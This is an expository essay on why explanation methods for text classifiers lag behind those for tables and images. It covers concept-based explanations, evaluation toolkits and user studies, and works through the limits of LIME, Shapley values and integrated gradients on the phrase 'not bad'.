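# Why explanations of text models lag behind those for tables and images, and why human-friendly concepts are hard to find

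## What an explanation method does with tables, images and text

Explanation methods are meant to show why a machine-learning model gave a certain output. The field that builds and tests them is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. It exists because many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, use so many numerical steps that nobody can follow how they reach their answers. Researchers call such a model a black box. Engineers want explanations to find faults before a model goes into use, and someone denied a loan by a model wants to know what to do about it. European data-protection law also gives people at least some right to an explanation of automated decisions, although legal scholars disagree about how far that right goes.

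Most research on explanation methods deals with tables, images and text. In *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023) sorted the methods by kind of data and form of explanation, and judged that those for text lagged behind the rest. Much of the reason is that the kinds of data differ in what an explanation method can work with.

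### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision-maker. The explanation has to be an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker, and people have to be able to understand it. A model is a function b that turns an input x, with parts x₁, …, xₘ, into an output y = b(x). An explanation method takes b and either one input or a whole dataset, and returns an account e of what drove the output. Often e is a list of numbers e₁, …, eₘ, one for each part of the input. This form is called feature attribution, though work on tables usually calls it feature importance.

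A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the bank's model turned down a particular applicant. A global explanation covers the logic of the whole model, for instance through a single decision tree that imitates the model's answers for all applicants. Such trees can grow so deep that they are hard to read.

Methods also differ in when the explanation arises. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method from 2016, makes altered copies of an input, collects the model's outputs for them, fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs and presents the weights as the explanation. Built-in explanations come from the model's own design, so they need no second procedure. If the bank uses a small decision tree, for example, the path from the top of the tree to the refusal explains the refusal.

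The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Guidotti and colleagues mention a classifier for telling wolves from huskies that labelled animals as wolves solely because there was snow in the background. An explanation that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but a false one that highlighted the animal's jaw would probably convince more people.

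For text, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then produces a sentence about the model's decision. The sentence may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the model works. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince whether or not the model was correct, and treats pursuing it as an ethical issue. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validation as an open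 problem.

### A loan application, a photograph and a film review

A loan model receives a row of a table, with columns such as age, income and education. Each column means the same thing in every row, so an explanation can refer to "income" without defining it. In a toy example from Bodria and colleagues, the model refuses an applicant, and the feature importance scores are 0.8 for age, 0.0 for income and −0.2 for education. The scores show the direction and strength of each feature's influence, so age counted strongly towards refusal, income had no effect, and education counted slightly against refusal.

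Another form of explanation is a rule. In a second toy example, the rule is that the model refuses anyone under 40 with an income below 30,000 and at most a bachelor's degree, which covers an 18-year-old school-leaver who earns 15,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, that is, an input x′ as close as possible to x for which b(x′) differs from b(x). For this applicant, the change might be to an income above 40,000 and at least a bachelor's degree. A counterfactual that required the applicant to be older would be correct but useless, so somebody has to specify which columns may change. The last form is a prototype, a typical record of a class that the reader can compare with the case being explained.

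A table column can be hard to read even when its meaning is fixed. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, one of the rules in the survey contains the conditions "Race > 0.86" and "WorkClass ≤ 3.41", because the dataset stores categories as numbers. A key to the codes can solve this problem, and the same key works for every row.

The model receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values. No pixel has a meaning of its own, since the one in the top left corner may be sky in one picture and wallpaper in another. But neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, and a person sees the region they form at a glance. Saliency maps, the most common form of explanation for images, rely on this. A saliency map is a matrix with a score for each pixel, usually displayed in red if the pixel counted towards the predicted class and in blue if it counted against it. Some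 methods first divide the picture into patches and score those.

The preprint of the survey *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) includes an ice-hockey photograph labelled "puck". One method highlighted the ice, two the player's stick, one the fans in the background and one the player. Anyone can see within seconds that the methods disagree, but not which of them is faithful.

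For the same photograph, concept attribution scores how much properties such as ice, hockey players and cheering fans matter to the class. The user supplies sample pictures of each property. Here, ice and players mattered and fans did not. Images can also be explained with prototypes and counterfactuals. Prototypes, such as a set of typical aeroplane pictures, can show that a dataset contains mostly passenger planes in the sky. Counterfactuals for handwritten digits can turn one digit into another by changing very few pixels, but they are less useful as explanations when a person barely notices the change.

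A language model processes a film review as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bodria and colleagues write that text lacks "a regular structure". The fifth word of one review has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. The same is true of pixels in images, but neighbouring pixels form regions that a person can take in at a glance, and neighbouring words do not. What a word contributes also depends on the words around it. The survey gives the example of "The movie is not bad" and "The movie is that bad", which both contain "bad", though the model should classify the first as positive and the second as negative. A score for "bad" in one review is therefore a poor guide to "bad" in the next, whereas a score for income in a table at least concerns the same quantity each time.

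A real review from the preprint is messier. Its writer grants that the film is not that bad, says that the director "sucks", and complains about love in the films of Jean-Claude Van Damme, so the word "love" is part of a complaint. The software also splits "Damme" into "dam" and "me", and a method that scores tokens has to score each half.

Bodria and colleagues write that changing a single word can deeply alter the meaning of a sentence, and a page later that it hardly alters it. Both can be true, depending on the word. Removing "not" from "not bad" reverses the judgment, while removing "the" from a sentence barely changes its meaning.

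Word highlighting adapts the saliency map to text by giving each word a score and a colour. Attention maps show weights that many language models compute internally to relate words to one another. The weights for N words form an N × N matrix, so a 200-word review produces 40,000 cells. The survey advises against relying on attention maps as explanations. Written explanations give the reasons in sentences, which developers can produce from templates or with a language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) finds that explanations written by a language model are more plausible than other forms but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Prototypes and counterfactuals also exist for text, but they are harder to produce, since a counterfactual review has to remain grammatical and believable.

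Guidotti and colleagues call the table the most understandable data format for people, although they add that images and texts are perhaps even easier for the human brain. The difficulty arises on the model's side. Learning algorithms can use tables largely as they are, but images and texts first have to be converted into vectors, long lists of numbers that mean little to a reader. The models that process these vectors are usually neural networks, and the simple models that people can inspect do not apply directly. An explanation method therefore has to translate the numbers back into something a person would recognise. For an image, it can at least lay the result over the picture. If it highlights words in a review, the reader still has to read the text, and the highlighting does not show what those words meant together.

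### Why a score for every word may not be enough

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and that covers many different inputs, such as "stripes" in photographs of animals or "rude service" in restaurant reviews. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely relates concepts to the way people group similar examples. Text is more complicated because it can convey a concept explicitly or implicitly, a distinction that *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models, includes in its definition. A diner who writes that the waiter rolled his eyes and walked off has described rude service without using either word. No single token carries the concept, so a method that can only assign scores to tokens has no obvious way to represent it.

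As the survey appears to use the phrase, a human-friendly explanation is built from such concepts, so that a reader with no training in machine learning can use it. In the preprint's example, people say that an animal has stripes, not that the fifth pixel of its image has a value of 28. An explanation of why the model answered "zebra" should therefore show how much the stripes counted.

Scores for single pixels and words can be useful. An engineer who sees that a wolf classifier gives high scores to snow has found a fault, and can act on it without a theory of concepts. Bodria and colleagues therefore recommend such low-level scores to experts who want to test a model's robustness, but say that a general audience needs something else. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment that used pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom, and two models, one that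 relied on the caption and one that relied on the object. Fifty people recruited online had to work out from explanations which model was which. With saliency maps 52% got it right, about what guessing would achieve. With concept scores they were almost always right. The comparison probably favors the concept scores, because participants had to choose between caption and object, and those were presumably the concepts that the scores described. The test also covered only images and two models, but 52% is still a poor result for the most popular form of explanation on such a simple question.

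Tables mostly avoid this problem because most of their columns are already concepts. "Income" has a name and applies to every applicant, so a rule or counterfactual based on columns uses words the applicant knows. This is probably why Bodria and colleagues recommend rules for non-experts but find that importance scores alone, even for tables, may be too difficult for ordinary users. For images and text, someone has to supply the concepts. *LIBERTy* still describes concept-based explanation of language models as underexplored compared with methods that score tokens, even though concepts would save the reader much of the work of going through a long text.

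### The survey's judgement

In their preprint, Bodria and colleagues wrote that explanations of text data were "at the very early stages compared to tabular data and images". The 2023 journal version kept the phrase but applied it to "classifiers acting on text data". The narrower wording fits the evidence, because the survey covered text mainly through classification, where most of the methods were, and its own comparisons used three sentiment analysis datasets. It largely left out translation and question answering. In both versions, they attribute the lag to language processing being a very complex field in which human-friendly explanations are hard to find.

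Both also suggest that researchers could build explanations of text from higher-level concepts, and could get people to help supply those concepts, as concept attribution already did for images. The journal version adds that text generators might turn an explanation into a narrative for non-expert users. The first two approaches overlap in practice. Bodria and colleagues report that several methods for images looked for concepts automatically, but none could ensure that a person would understand the concepts it found. The alternative was to have people choose the concepts by hand, which the survey considered a minor drawback for images.

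## How large the gap is

The survey by Bodria and colleagues gives a first measure of the lag. It has one table of methods for each kind of data, with 30 entries for tabular data, 36 for images and 21 for text. The tables label each method as either specific to that kind of data or usable on any.

| Entries in the survey's tables | Tabular data | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 30 | 36 | 21 |
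| Made for this kind of data only | 21 | 26 | 13 |
| Usable on any kind of data | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Methods that score parts of the input | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| Scoring methods made for this kind of data only | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Text comes last, although general methods make up only a slightly larger share of its entries (38%) than of those for tables (30%) or images (28%). The contrast is in the scoring methods, since all six that score words are general ones, such as LIME, and five of them also appear in the table for images. Bodria and colleagues write that highlighting became the most popular explanation for text too because image methods need only minor changes to work on it. Borrowed methods are not necessarily worse. The zero in the last row may be partly a matter of convenience, because developers who already have a general tool have less reason to write one specifically for text.

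The 13 methods made for text fall to seven once one duplicate and five doubtful entries are removed. LASTS appears twice. Three methods display attention weights, a form of explanation the survey advises against. Two more, Polyjuice and GYC, generate altered versions of a sentence, and their developers did not design them specifically for explaining models. The counts for tables and images also shrink, but by less. Six of the image entries are Grad-CAM, which colours the regions that mattered to a late layer of the network, and its close relatives. Five of the table entries turn a complicated model into a single decision tree, and three of those five date from the 1990s, so work on tables also began earlier. Counting each family once leaves 17 methods for tables and 21 for images. The entries could be merged differently, but it would be hard to eliminate the gap that way.

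The most relevant difference for human-friendly explanations is in concept attribution methods, for which the survey has seven entries on images and none on text.

However, Bodria and colleagues chose the methods in these tables by citations, place of publication and whether working code was available, and they generally admitted work without code only if it had more than 150 citations. The counts therefore measure how many well-known tools a practitioner could use, not how much research exists. A young line of research would have a low count even if it was growing fast.

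### Tools for checking explanations

*Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a survey by Le, Nauta and colleagues from the 2023 IJCAI conference, covers software toolkits that help developers test explanations. A search in December 2022 found 17 with at least one evaluation metric. Eleven support images and nine support tables. Judging by the survey's list of individual metrics, four have a metric ready for text: CompareXAI, Doctor XAVIer, InterpretDL and ExPMRC. Some metrics in other toolkits could probably handle text after small changes. Quantus, the toolkit that Le and colleagues recommend to most developers, did not support text at the time, though its makers had promised to add it next.

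Le and colleagues also checked which of twelve criteria the metrics measure, using the list in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). The criteria include correctness (another name for faithfulness), continuity (similar inputs should get similar explanations) and coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe, which corresponds to plausibility). The toolkits cover an average of five criteria for importance scores and heatmaps on images and tables, but only one for localisation explanations of text, which mark the words that counted without scoring them.

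That comparison exaggerates the gap because it is between two different forms of explanation. For importance scores alone, the toolkits cover five criteria for images, five for tables and two for text. For localisation, they cover two criteria for images, one for text and none for tables. Text is still behind on importance scores, which matter most in practice. Le and colleagues counted 16 metrics for the correctness of such scores on images, 14 on tables and three on text. For continuity, they counted eight on images, seven on tables and none on text, so a developer who wanted to know whether a slight rewording would change an explanation had no ready-made metric.

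No toolkit had a metric for five of the twelve criteria, whether the data was text, images or tables. The five include covariate complexity, which covers whether an explanation uses concepts that people understand, and context, which is the explanation's relevance to the user's needs. Of the twelve criteria, these two are probably the closest to what Bodria and colleagues mean by human-friendly. Le and colleagues suggest that user studies suit criteria such as context better than automatic tests do.

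Text is comparatively well supplied with datasets that include reference explanations. Five of the toolkits include such datasets, and ExPMRC alone has four for text, with about 4,100 reading-comprehension questions in English and Chinese. But its reference explanations are passages that annotators marked as evidence for the answer. An explanation that picks out the same passage agrees with the annotators, but the model may have used something else to reach its answer. ExPMRC's score is named "correctness", while Le and colleagues classify it under coherence. Two toolkits for tables instead use artificial data, for which the developers know the rule that produced each answer. This comes closer to testing faithfulness, provided the model has learned the rule.

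A large supply of metrics does not make evaluation reliable either. Le and colleagues took one popular metric, infidelity, and ran it in several toolkits on the same picture of a handwritten digit. Infidelity disturbs the input by a random amount I and compares the change in output that the explanation's scores e imply with the change that occurs:

E[(I·e − (b(x) − b(x − I)))²]

Here b is the model, x is the input and E is the average over many disturbances. A lower score is better. For the attribution method Integrated Gradients, the original code gave 1.21, InterpretDL 2.36, Captum 5,735 and Quantus 24,780. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to how each toolkit disturbs the image by default. The three explanation methods ranked in the same order in every toolkit, so comparisons within a toolkit are still useful, but comparing scores from different papers is of little use. These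 differences arose even for images, which have more metrics than any other kind of data.

Papers that introduce explanation methods have often evaluated them weakly. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 such papers from twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Just over a fifth tested the method on people, and fewer than a quarter of those used experts in the relevant field. These figures combine all kinds of data. The review also sorts the papers by kind of data, but its choice of conferences would affect any comparison between images and text, because it includes two conferences devoted to computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and one devoted to language (ACL).

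### Studies with people in healthcare

A more recent review, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), covers 82 studies that presented explanations to users, found in a May 2024 search of five databases. In every study, a real model made the predictions and a reproducible procedure generated the explanations. Tabular data appeared in 35 studies, images in 27, time series in 12, video in eight, graphs in seven, text in four and audio in one. A few studies used more than one kind of data.

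The ratio of 35 to four may not hold outside healthcare. Many of the predictions hospitals want use tabular patient records or scans. In a field that relies on documents, such as law, the proportions could easily be reversed. The review also covered only models that predict things such as disease or risk, nearly all of them classifiers, so it excluded systems that write text. Still, the count shows that very few studies offer evidence from users about explanations of medical text.

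The four text studies had unusual participants. All but seven of the 82 studies relied on people with formal medical training, and all four text studies are among those seven. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also identify three studies that tested how people with a particular health condition dealt with the explanations, and two of these involved text. Four studies are too few to support a general claim, but in this sample the studies of tables and images mostly tested explanations on professionals, so they cannot be counted as evidence that explanations of tables work for lay people.

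### Tabular data as the neglected case

Some researchers think explanations of models for tables lag behind those for text. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) argue that most explanation techniques were designed for images and text and later adapted to tables. They say researchers seldom run functionally-grounded evaluations, which need no human participants, on tabular models, and that even LIME is typically used and assessed on images.

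Their reasons concern the structure of tables, which can mix numbers with categories and have many empty cells. Neighbouring columns need not be related, unlike neighbouring pixels or the words of a sentence. A test that alters the input may therefore produce combinations of values that make little sense. Velmurugan and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the results of adapted tests changed with the settings, so a good or bad score might come from the test itself.

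This is a fair warning, but weak evidence that tables are worse off than text. The claim about where techniques come from appears in the paper's introduction and relies on an earlier survey. The paper's own review includes only studies that deal with tabular data, 65 in all, so it cannot compare tables with anything else. The counts from Bodria and colleagues also suggest the opposite, since 21 of their 30 methods for tables were made specifically for tables. Velmurugan and colleagues' point about the quality of the results has better support. When Bodria and colleagues tested LIME on a census dataset, its faithfulness scores were between 0.03 and 0.10, on a measure where higher is better.

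The two positions can be reconciled because named columns make an explanation easier to read but do little to help a method estimate how much each column affected the model's output. Unrelated columns of different types can even make that estimate harder. Explanations of table models can therefore be the easiest to read and still be unreliable.

A stronger objection to the claim of a lag is that most of the evidence for it is old. The papers Nauta and colleagues reviewed end in 2020, the toolkit search took place in 2022, and the survey by Bodria and colleagues appeared in 2023. Since then, much interpretability research has focused on language models, including attempts to describe their internal parts in words. *LIBERTy* and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* are from this period. The healthcare review is recent, but its search ended in May 2024 and its subject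 excludes most of this work. If someone counted new methods today, text might well come first.

### Three gaps in one claim

"Very early stages" could refer to the number of methods, how well researchers have tested them, or whether an ordinary reader learns anything from them. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

In 2023, there were fewer methods for explaining text models than for explaining models of tables or images. This gap is the easiest to close, because each general scoring method that someone adapts to text adds to the total. Newer work on language models has probably narrowed it a good deal, but a method that helps a researcher inspect a model's internals is of little direct use to someone who wants to know why a filter blocked their message.

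Text lagged in ready-made metrics for evaluating explanations, especially for faithfulness and stability. But the standard it lagged behind was itself poor. Many papers offered only anecdotes, and the toolkits disagreed widely about a single digit, so text could catch up with images and still lack trustworthy tests.

The survey's judgement seems most likely to hold for usefulness to lay people, though the counts are only indirect evidence of this. For non-experts, Bodria and colleagues recommend rules for tables and concepts for images, and their list has eleven entries for the first and seven for the second. For text, it has one rule-based method, Anchor, which is a general method, and no concept methods. It does include counterfactuals for text, though they are hard to produce. In 2023, a person without technical training who asked why a model had judged a review to be negative would most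 likely have received the review with some of its words highlighted.

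## Scoring words, and why it is harder than scoring columns or image regions

The numbers behind such highlights usually come from LIME, Shapley values or integrated gradients. All three methods compare the model's output for the real input with its output when part of the input is missing. There are passable ways to leave the income out of a loan application or a region out of a photograph, but no good way to leave a word out of a review. This causes much of the trouble with explanations of text.

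### LIME: deleting words at random

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME to explain a single output of any model. LIME first turns the input into parts that can be present or absent. In a review, the parts are its distinct words. In a photograph, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out a patch to make it absent. In a table, LIME divides each column into ranges, so a part might be "income between 10,000 and 20,000".

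Each altered copy z is then a list of ones and zeros, where z_j is 1 if part j is present and 0 if it is absent. The weighted sum that LIME fits to the model's outputs b(z) is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

LIME chooses the w's that minimize the sum of π(z)·(b(z) − g(z))² over all copies. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted w's are the scores, and the reader usually sees only the largest few.

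Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with a text of d distinct words. For each of 5,000 copies, it draws a number s between 1 and d, picks s words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. The weight of the copy is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy that has lost one of 20 words gets a weight of 0.99, and one that has lost half of them gets 0.50. It makes no difference which words are missing, so a review without "the" counts as just as close to the original as the same review without "not". The bandwidth matters too. In one example, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose.

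Because s can be any number up to d, the average copy is missing about half its words. Most copies are therefore fragments, unlike anything in the model's training data. A photograph with grey patches is unnatural too, but the uncovered parts stay in place and look the same. Deleting words moves the remaining ones together, which can change what they mean. If LIME deletes "bad" and "just", "The film is not bad, just boring" becomes "The film is not boring".

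Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that, for linear models and simple decision trees, LIME gives large scores to the words that matter. But the models in their analysis receive a review as a list of word counts, adjusted for how common each word is, without word order. For these models a fragment of a review is just a shorter list, so the proof gives little reassurance about models that read whole sentences. The number of copies that guarantees stable scores also grows with up to the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so twice as many words can require 512 times as many copies. This bound is probably far too cautious, but LIME is unstable in practice. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper about displaying such scores in right-to-left languages, describes LIME as popular despite documented instability across repeated runs.

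LIME has nevertheless found real faults in text models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Scoring each word was enough to reveal this fault because it lay in single words.

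### Putting something else in the gap

A method can also replace a part with something neutral instead of deleting it. For income, it can use the incomes of other applicants and average the results. For an image region, it can use grey or the average colour of the surrounding pixels. But no word is neutral in every sentence, and even the padding token that software uses to fill up short texts has an effect. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave this sentence a probability of 0.979 of being positive. With a padding token in place of the second comma, the probability fell to 0.890. Kim and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data, so replacing an unimportant token can lower the probability and make that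 token seem important.

Their remedy is to try the words that could plausibly have stood in the same position. BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, supplies the candidates and their probabilities, and the method averages the classifier's output over them:

b(x without token i) = Σ_w P(w | rest of the text) · b(x with w in position i)

Replacing the comma with "a" left the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" reduced the probability to 0.457, but BERT rated "not" as very unlikely there, so that replacement hardly affected the average. Across 500 explanations, words that the dataset labels as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

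This is an improvement, but the score now measures how the actual word compares with other words that would fit. If BERT can easily guess the word from its context, the average consists mostly of the original sentence, and the word gets a score near zero however much the classifier relied on it. The scores also depend on which candidates are used. *Double Trouble* (2021), a paper critical of the approach, used only the ten most likely tokens, and the resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the full method. The paper calls this fairly high, but the two versions could still highlight different words.

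### Shapley values and the phrase "not bad"

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, which is probably LIME's best-known rival. The calculation starts with all parts of the input missing and adds them one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Because that change can depend on which parts are already there, the method averages over every possible order. For an input with m parts, the score of part i is

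e_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [b(S with i) − b(S)]

where S runs through all sets of parts that do not contain i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and b(S) is the output when only those parts are present.

Suppose a classifier gives the empty text a 0.50 probability of being positive, "not" 0.35, "bad" 0.10 and "not bad" 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect from a classifier that handles negation correctly. The two words can be added to the empty text in only two orders.

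| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 | 0.75 − 0.35 = +0.40 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.75 − 0.10 = +0.65 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.25 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.25, the difference between the classifier's outputs for "not bad" and the empty text. But "bad" gets a score of zero, because it lowers the probability by 0.40 when added alone and raises it by 0.40 when added after "not", and the two effects cancel in the average. Software that colours words by their scores would leave "bad" uncoloured, and a reader would probably conclude that the classifier had ignored it.

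LIME has the same difficulty. If the four texts count equally in the fit, its weighted sum also gives 0.25 for "not" and 0 for "bad", and it misses each of the four outputs by 0.20. The random copies that Mardaoui and Garreau describe always lack at least one word, which here leaves only the three shorter texts. A sum fitted to those gives −0.15 for "not" and −0.40 for "bad", so it implies a probability of −0.05 for "not bad". A two-word text is an extreme case, but it shows how much the scores can depend on the choice of copies.

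Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind with three properties. The scores add up to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a strong argument for Shapley values, but the proof assumes that the model's output is already defined when parts are missing. Lundberg and Lee's software can fill gaps in a table with values from other rows, but the fifth word of one review can't stand in for the fifth word of another.

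The decision can change the sign of a score. If nothing else in the example changed, the score of "bad" would be −0.10 if the classifier gave the empty text a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.50, and +0.10 if it gave 0.30. Whether a word counts for or against the film would then depend on the probability the classifier gives an empty review, which may never have occurred in its training data.

Longer texts also have too many combinations of words to test them all. A table with ten columns has 1,024 combinations of present and missing columns, so software can try every one. A review with 200 words has 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, so the software has to estimate the scores from a sample, and nearly all of the texts in that sample are fragments. Images with many regions also require sampling, but their regions stay in place when others are removed.

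Scoring is also harder when a model splits words into pieces. If it reads "unfriendly" as "un" and "friendly", removing the first piece leaves a word with the opposite meaning. Theoretical work can avoid this problem by assuming that each token is a whole word, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) does for simplicity. In practice, a developer can treat all the pieces of a word as one part, but the word's Shapley value may then differ from the sum of the values its pieces would have received separately.

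### Scores for phrases and pairs of words

One reply to the "not bad" problem is to score phrases. If the two words form a single part, its score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and there is nothing left to cancel. Interaction methods instead keep the words separate and calculate how much the effect of one depends on the other:

b("not bad") − b("not") − b("bad") + b(empty text) = 0.75 − 0.35 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.80

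"Not" alone changes the output by −0.15, "bad" alone changes it by −0.40, and their combination adds 0.80, so the total is again 0.25. Shapley values divide the 0.80 equally between the words, so "bad" gets −0.40 + 0.40 = 0. Showing the three numbers separately would make clear that each word is negative by itself and that their combination is strongly positive, which is roughly how an English speaker would describe the phrase.

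In a longer text, other words can affect the result, so the Shapley interaction index repeats the calculation with different selections of those words present and takes a weighted average. This is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. A review with 200 distinct words has 19,900 pairs, and some phrases, such as "not that bad", involve three words. Considering only neighbouring words would leave 199 pairs, but it would miss the interaction between "not" and "bad" in "I would not call this film bad".

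Anchor, a rule-based method, searches for small sets of words that are enough to determine the output. In an example from Bodria and colleagues, the word "sucks" contributed to a negative classification, but when it was combined with "love", the classification became positive. A rule like this is easier to read than thousands of pair scores, but the reader still has to work out why those two words belong together.

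Columns of a table interact too. For example, a loan model may treat a low income differently for a student than for a pensioner. But ten columns have only 45 pairs, and each pair means the same thing in every row, so a developer can examine the pairs once and reuse what they learn. In text, the word "not" interacts with whatever it negates, and a pair that mattered in one review may never occur again. According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), nobody understands well how neural networks handle negation or combine meanings. Interaction scores can show that a model combined two words, but not how it combined them.

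### Integrated gradients: following a path from an empty input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Used as a score for that number, it can miss an influence that has already reached its limit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

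Their solution is to start at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, move in a straight line to the real input x and add up the gradients on the way:

e_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂b(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to b(x) − b(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, so the method usually needs far fewer runs of the model than LIME.

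Every point on the path from an income of zero to one of 30,000 is a possible income, and every point on the path from a black image to a photograph is a darker version of that photograph. This is not true of table columns that hold categories, since there is no value halfway between "nurse" and "bricklayer". With text, the problem affects every word. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number, but token 2,000 is not twice token 1,000, so a gradient with respect to that number would be meaningless. The method therefore has to work with the vector of numbers that the model uses to represent each token, scoring every coordinate and adding up the results.

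Most points between two word vectors do not correspond to any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) argues that gradients at such points can produce poor scores, because a language model learns to work with the vectors of real words. It replaces the straight line with a path through points closer to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts with evenly spaced points on the line and looks for suitable real words near each one. The 2021 method scored better than ordinary integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings, although the metrics for such comparisons also have weaknesses. Even if each point on the path is a real word, replacing every word in a review with one halfway to its baseline is unlikely to produce a sentence.

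The baseline is also less convincing for text. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives a black image as its example of an uninformative input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, though they admit that it is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. They also advise developers to check that the baseline gets a score near zero. This makes sense for an image classifier with a thousand classes, where a black image can get a low probability for "zebra". But the probabilities from a two-class sentiment classifier must add up to 1, so a neutral baseline would get about 0.50 for "positive", and a score near zero would mean near certainty that the text is negative.

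Like LIME, integrated gradients have revealed faults in text models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. The scores showed that the model sensibly linked "how many" to numeric answers, but also linked "charles" to yes-or-no answers without good reason.

Integrated gradients do no better with "not bad". Suppose the classifier's output along the path is 0.50 − 0.15u − 0.40v + 0.80uv, where u and v rise from 0 to 1 as "not" and "bad" appear. This formula reproduces the four probabilities in the example, and the method again gives 0.25 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with interactions between parts of the input.

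### Two mistakes in the survey's account

Bodria and colleagues give a different technical reason why gradient methods are hard to apply to text. Models usually average the vectors of all the words into one sentence vector, they write, and because a mean has no gradient, the method cannot pass the signal back to the individual words. This is wrong. If s = (v₁ + … + v_N)/N is the average of N word vectors, then

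∂b/∂v_i = (1/N) · ∂b/∂s

so the gradient exists and is easy to calculate. What is true is that every word gets the same gradient, so the gradient alone cannot tell them apart. Multiplying it by each word's own vector solves that problem. Bodria and colleagues use this very product as the point of comparison in their experiments on text, and they conclude that methods based on gradients perform better on text than LIME does.

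A model that only averages word vectors cannot distinguish "not bad" from "bad not". Language models such as BERT combine information from different words before any averaging, and gradients pass back through these earlier steps too.

The second mistake concerns integrated gradients. According to the survey, the method avoids the supposed problem by calculating a word's score as the difference between the sentence with the word and the sentence without it. That describes word removal. In the "not bad" example, removing "not" lowers the output by 0.65 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.40. These scores add up to 1.05, whereas completeness requires a total of 0.25. Integrated gradients also uses gradients at every point on its path, so it could not work if they did not exist.

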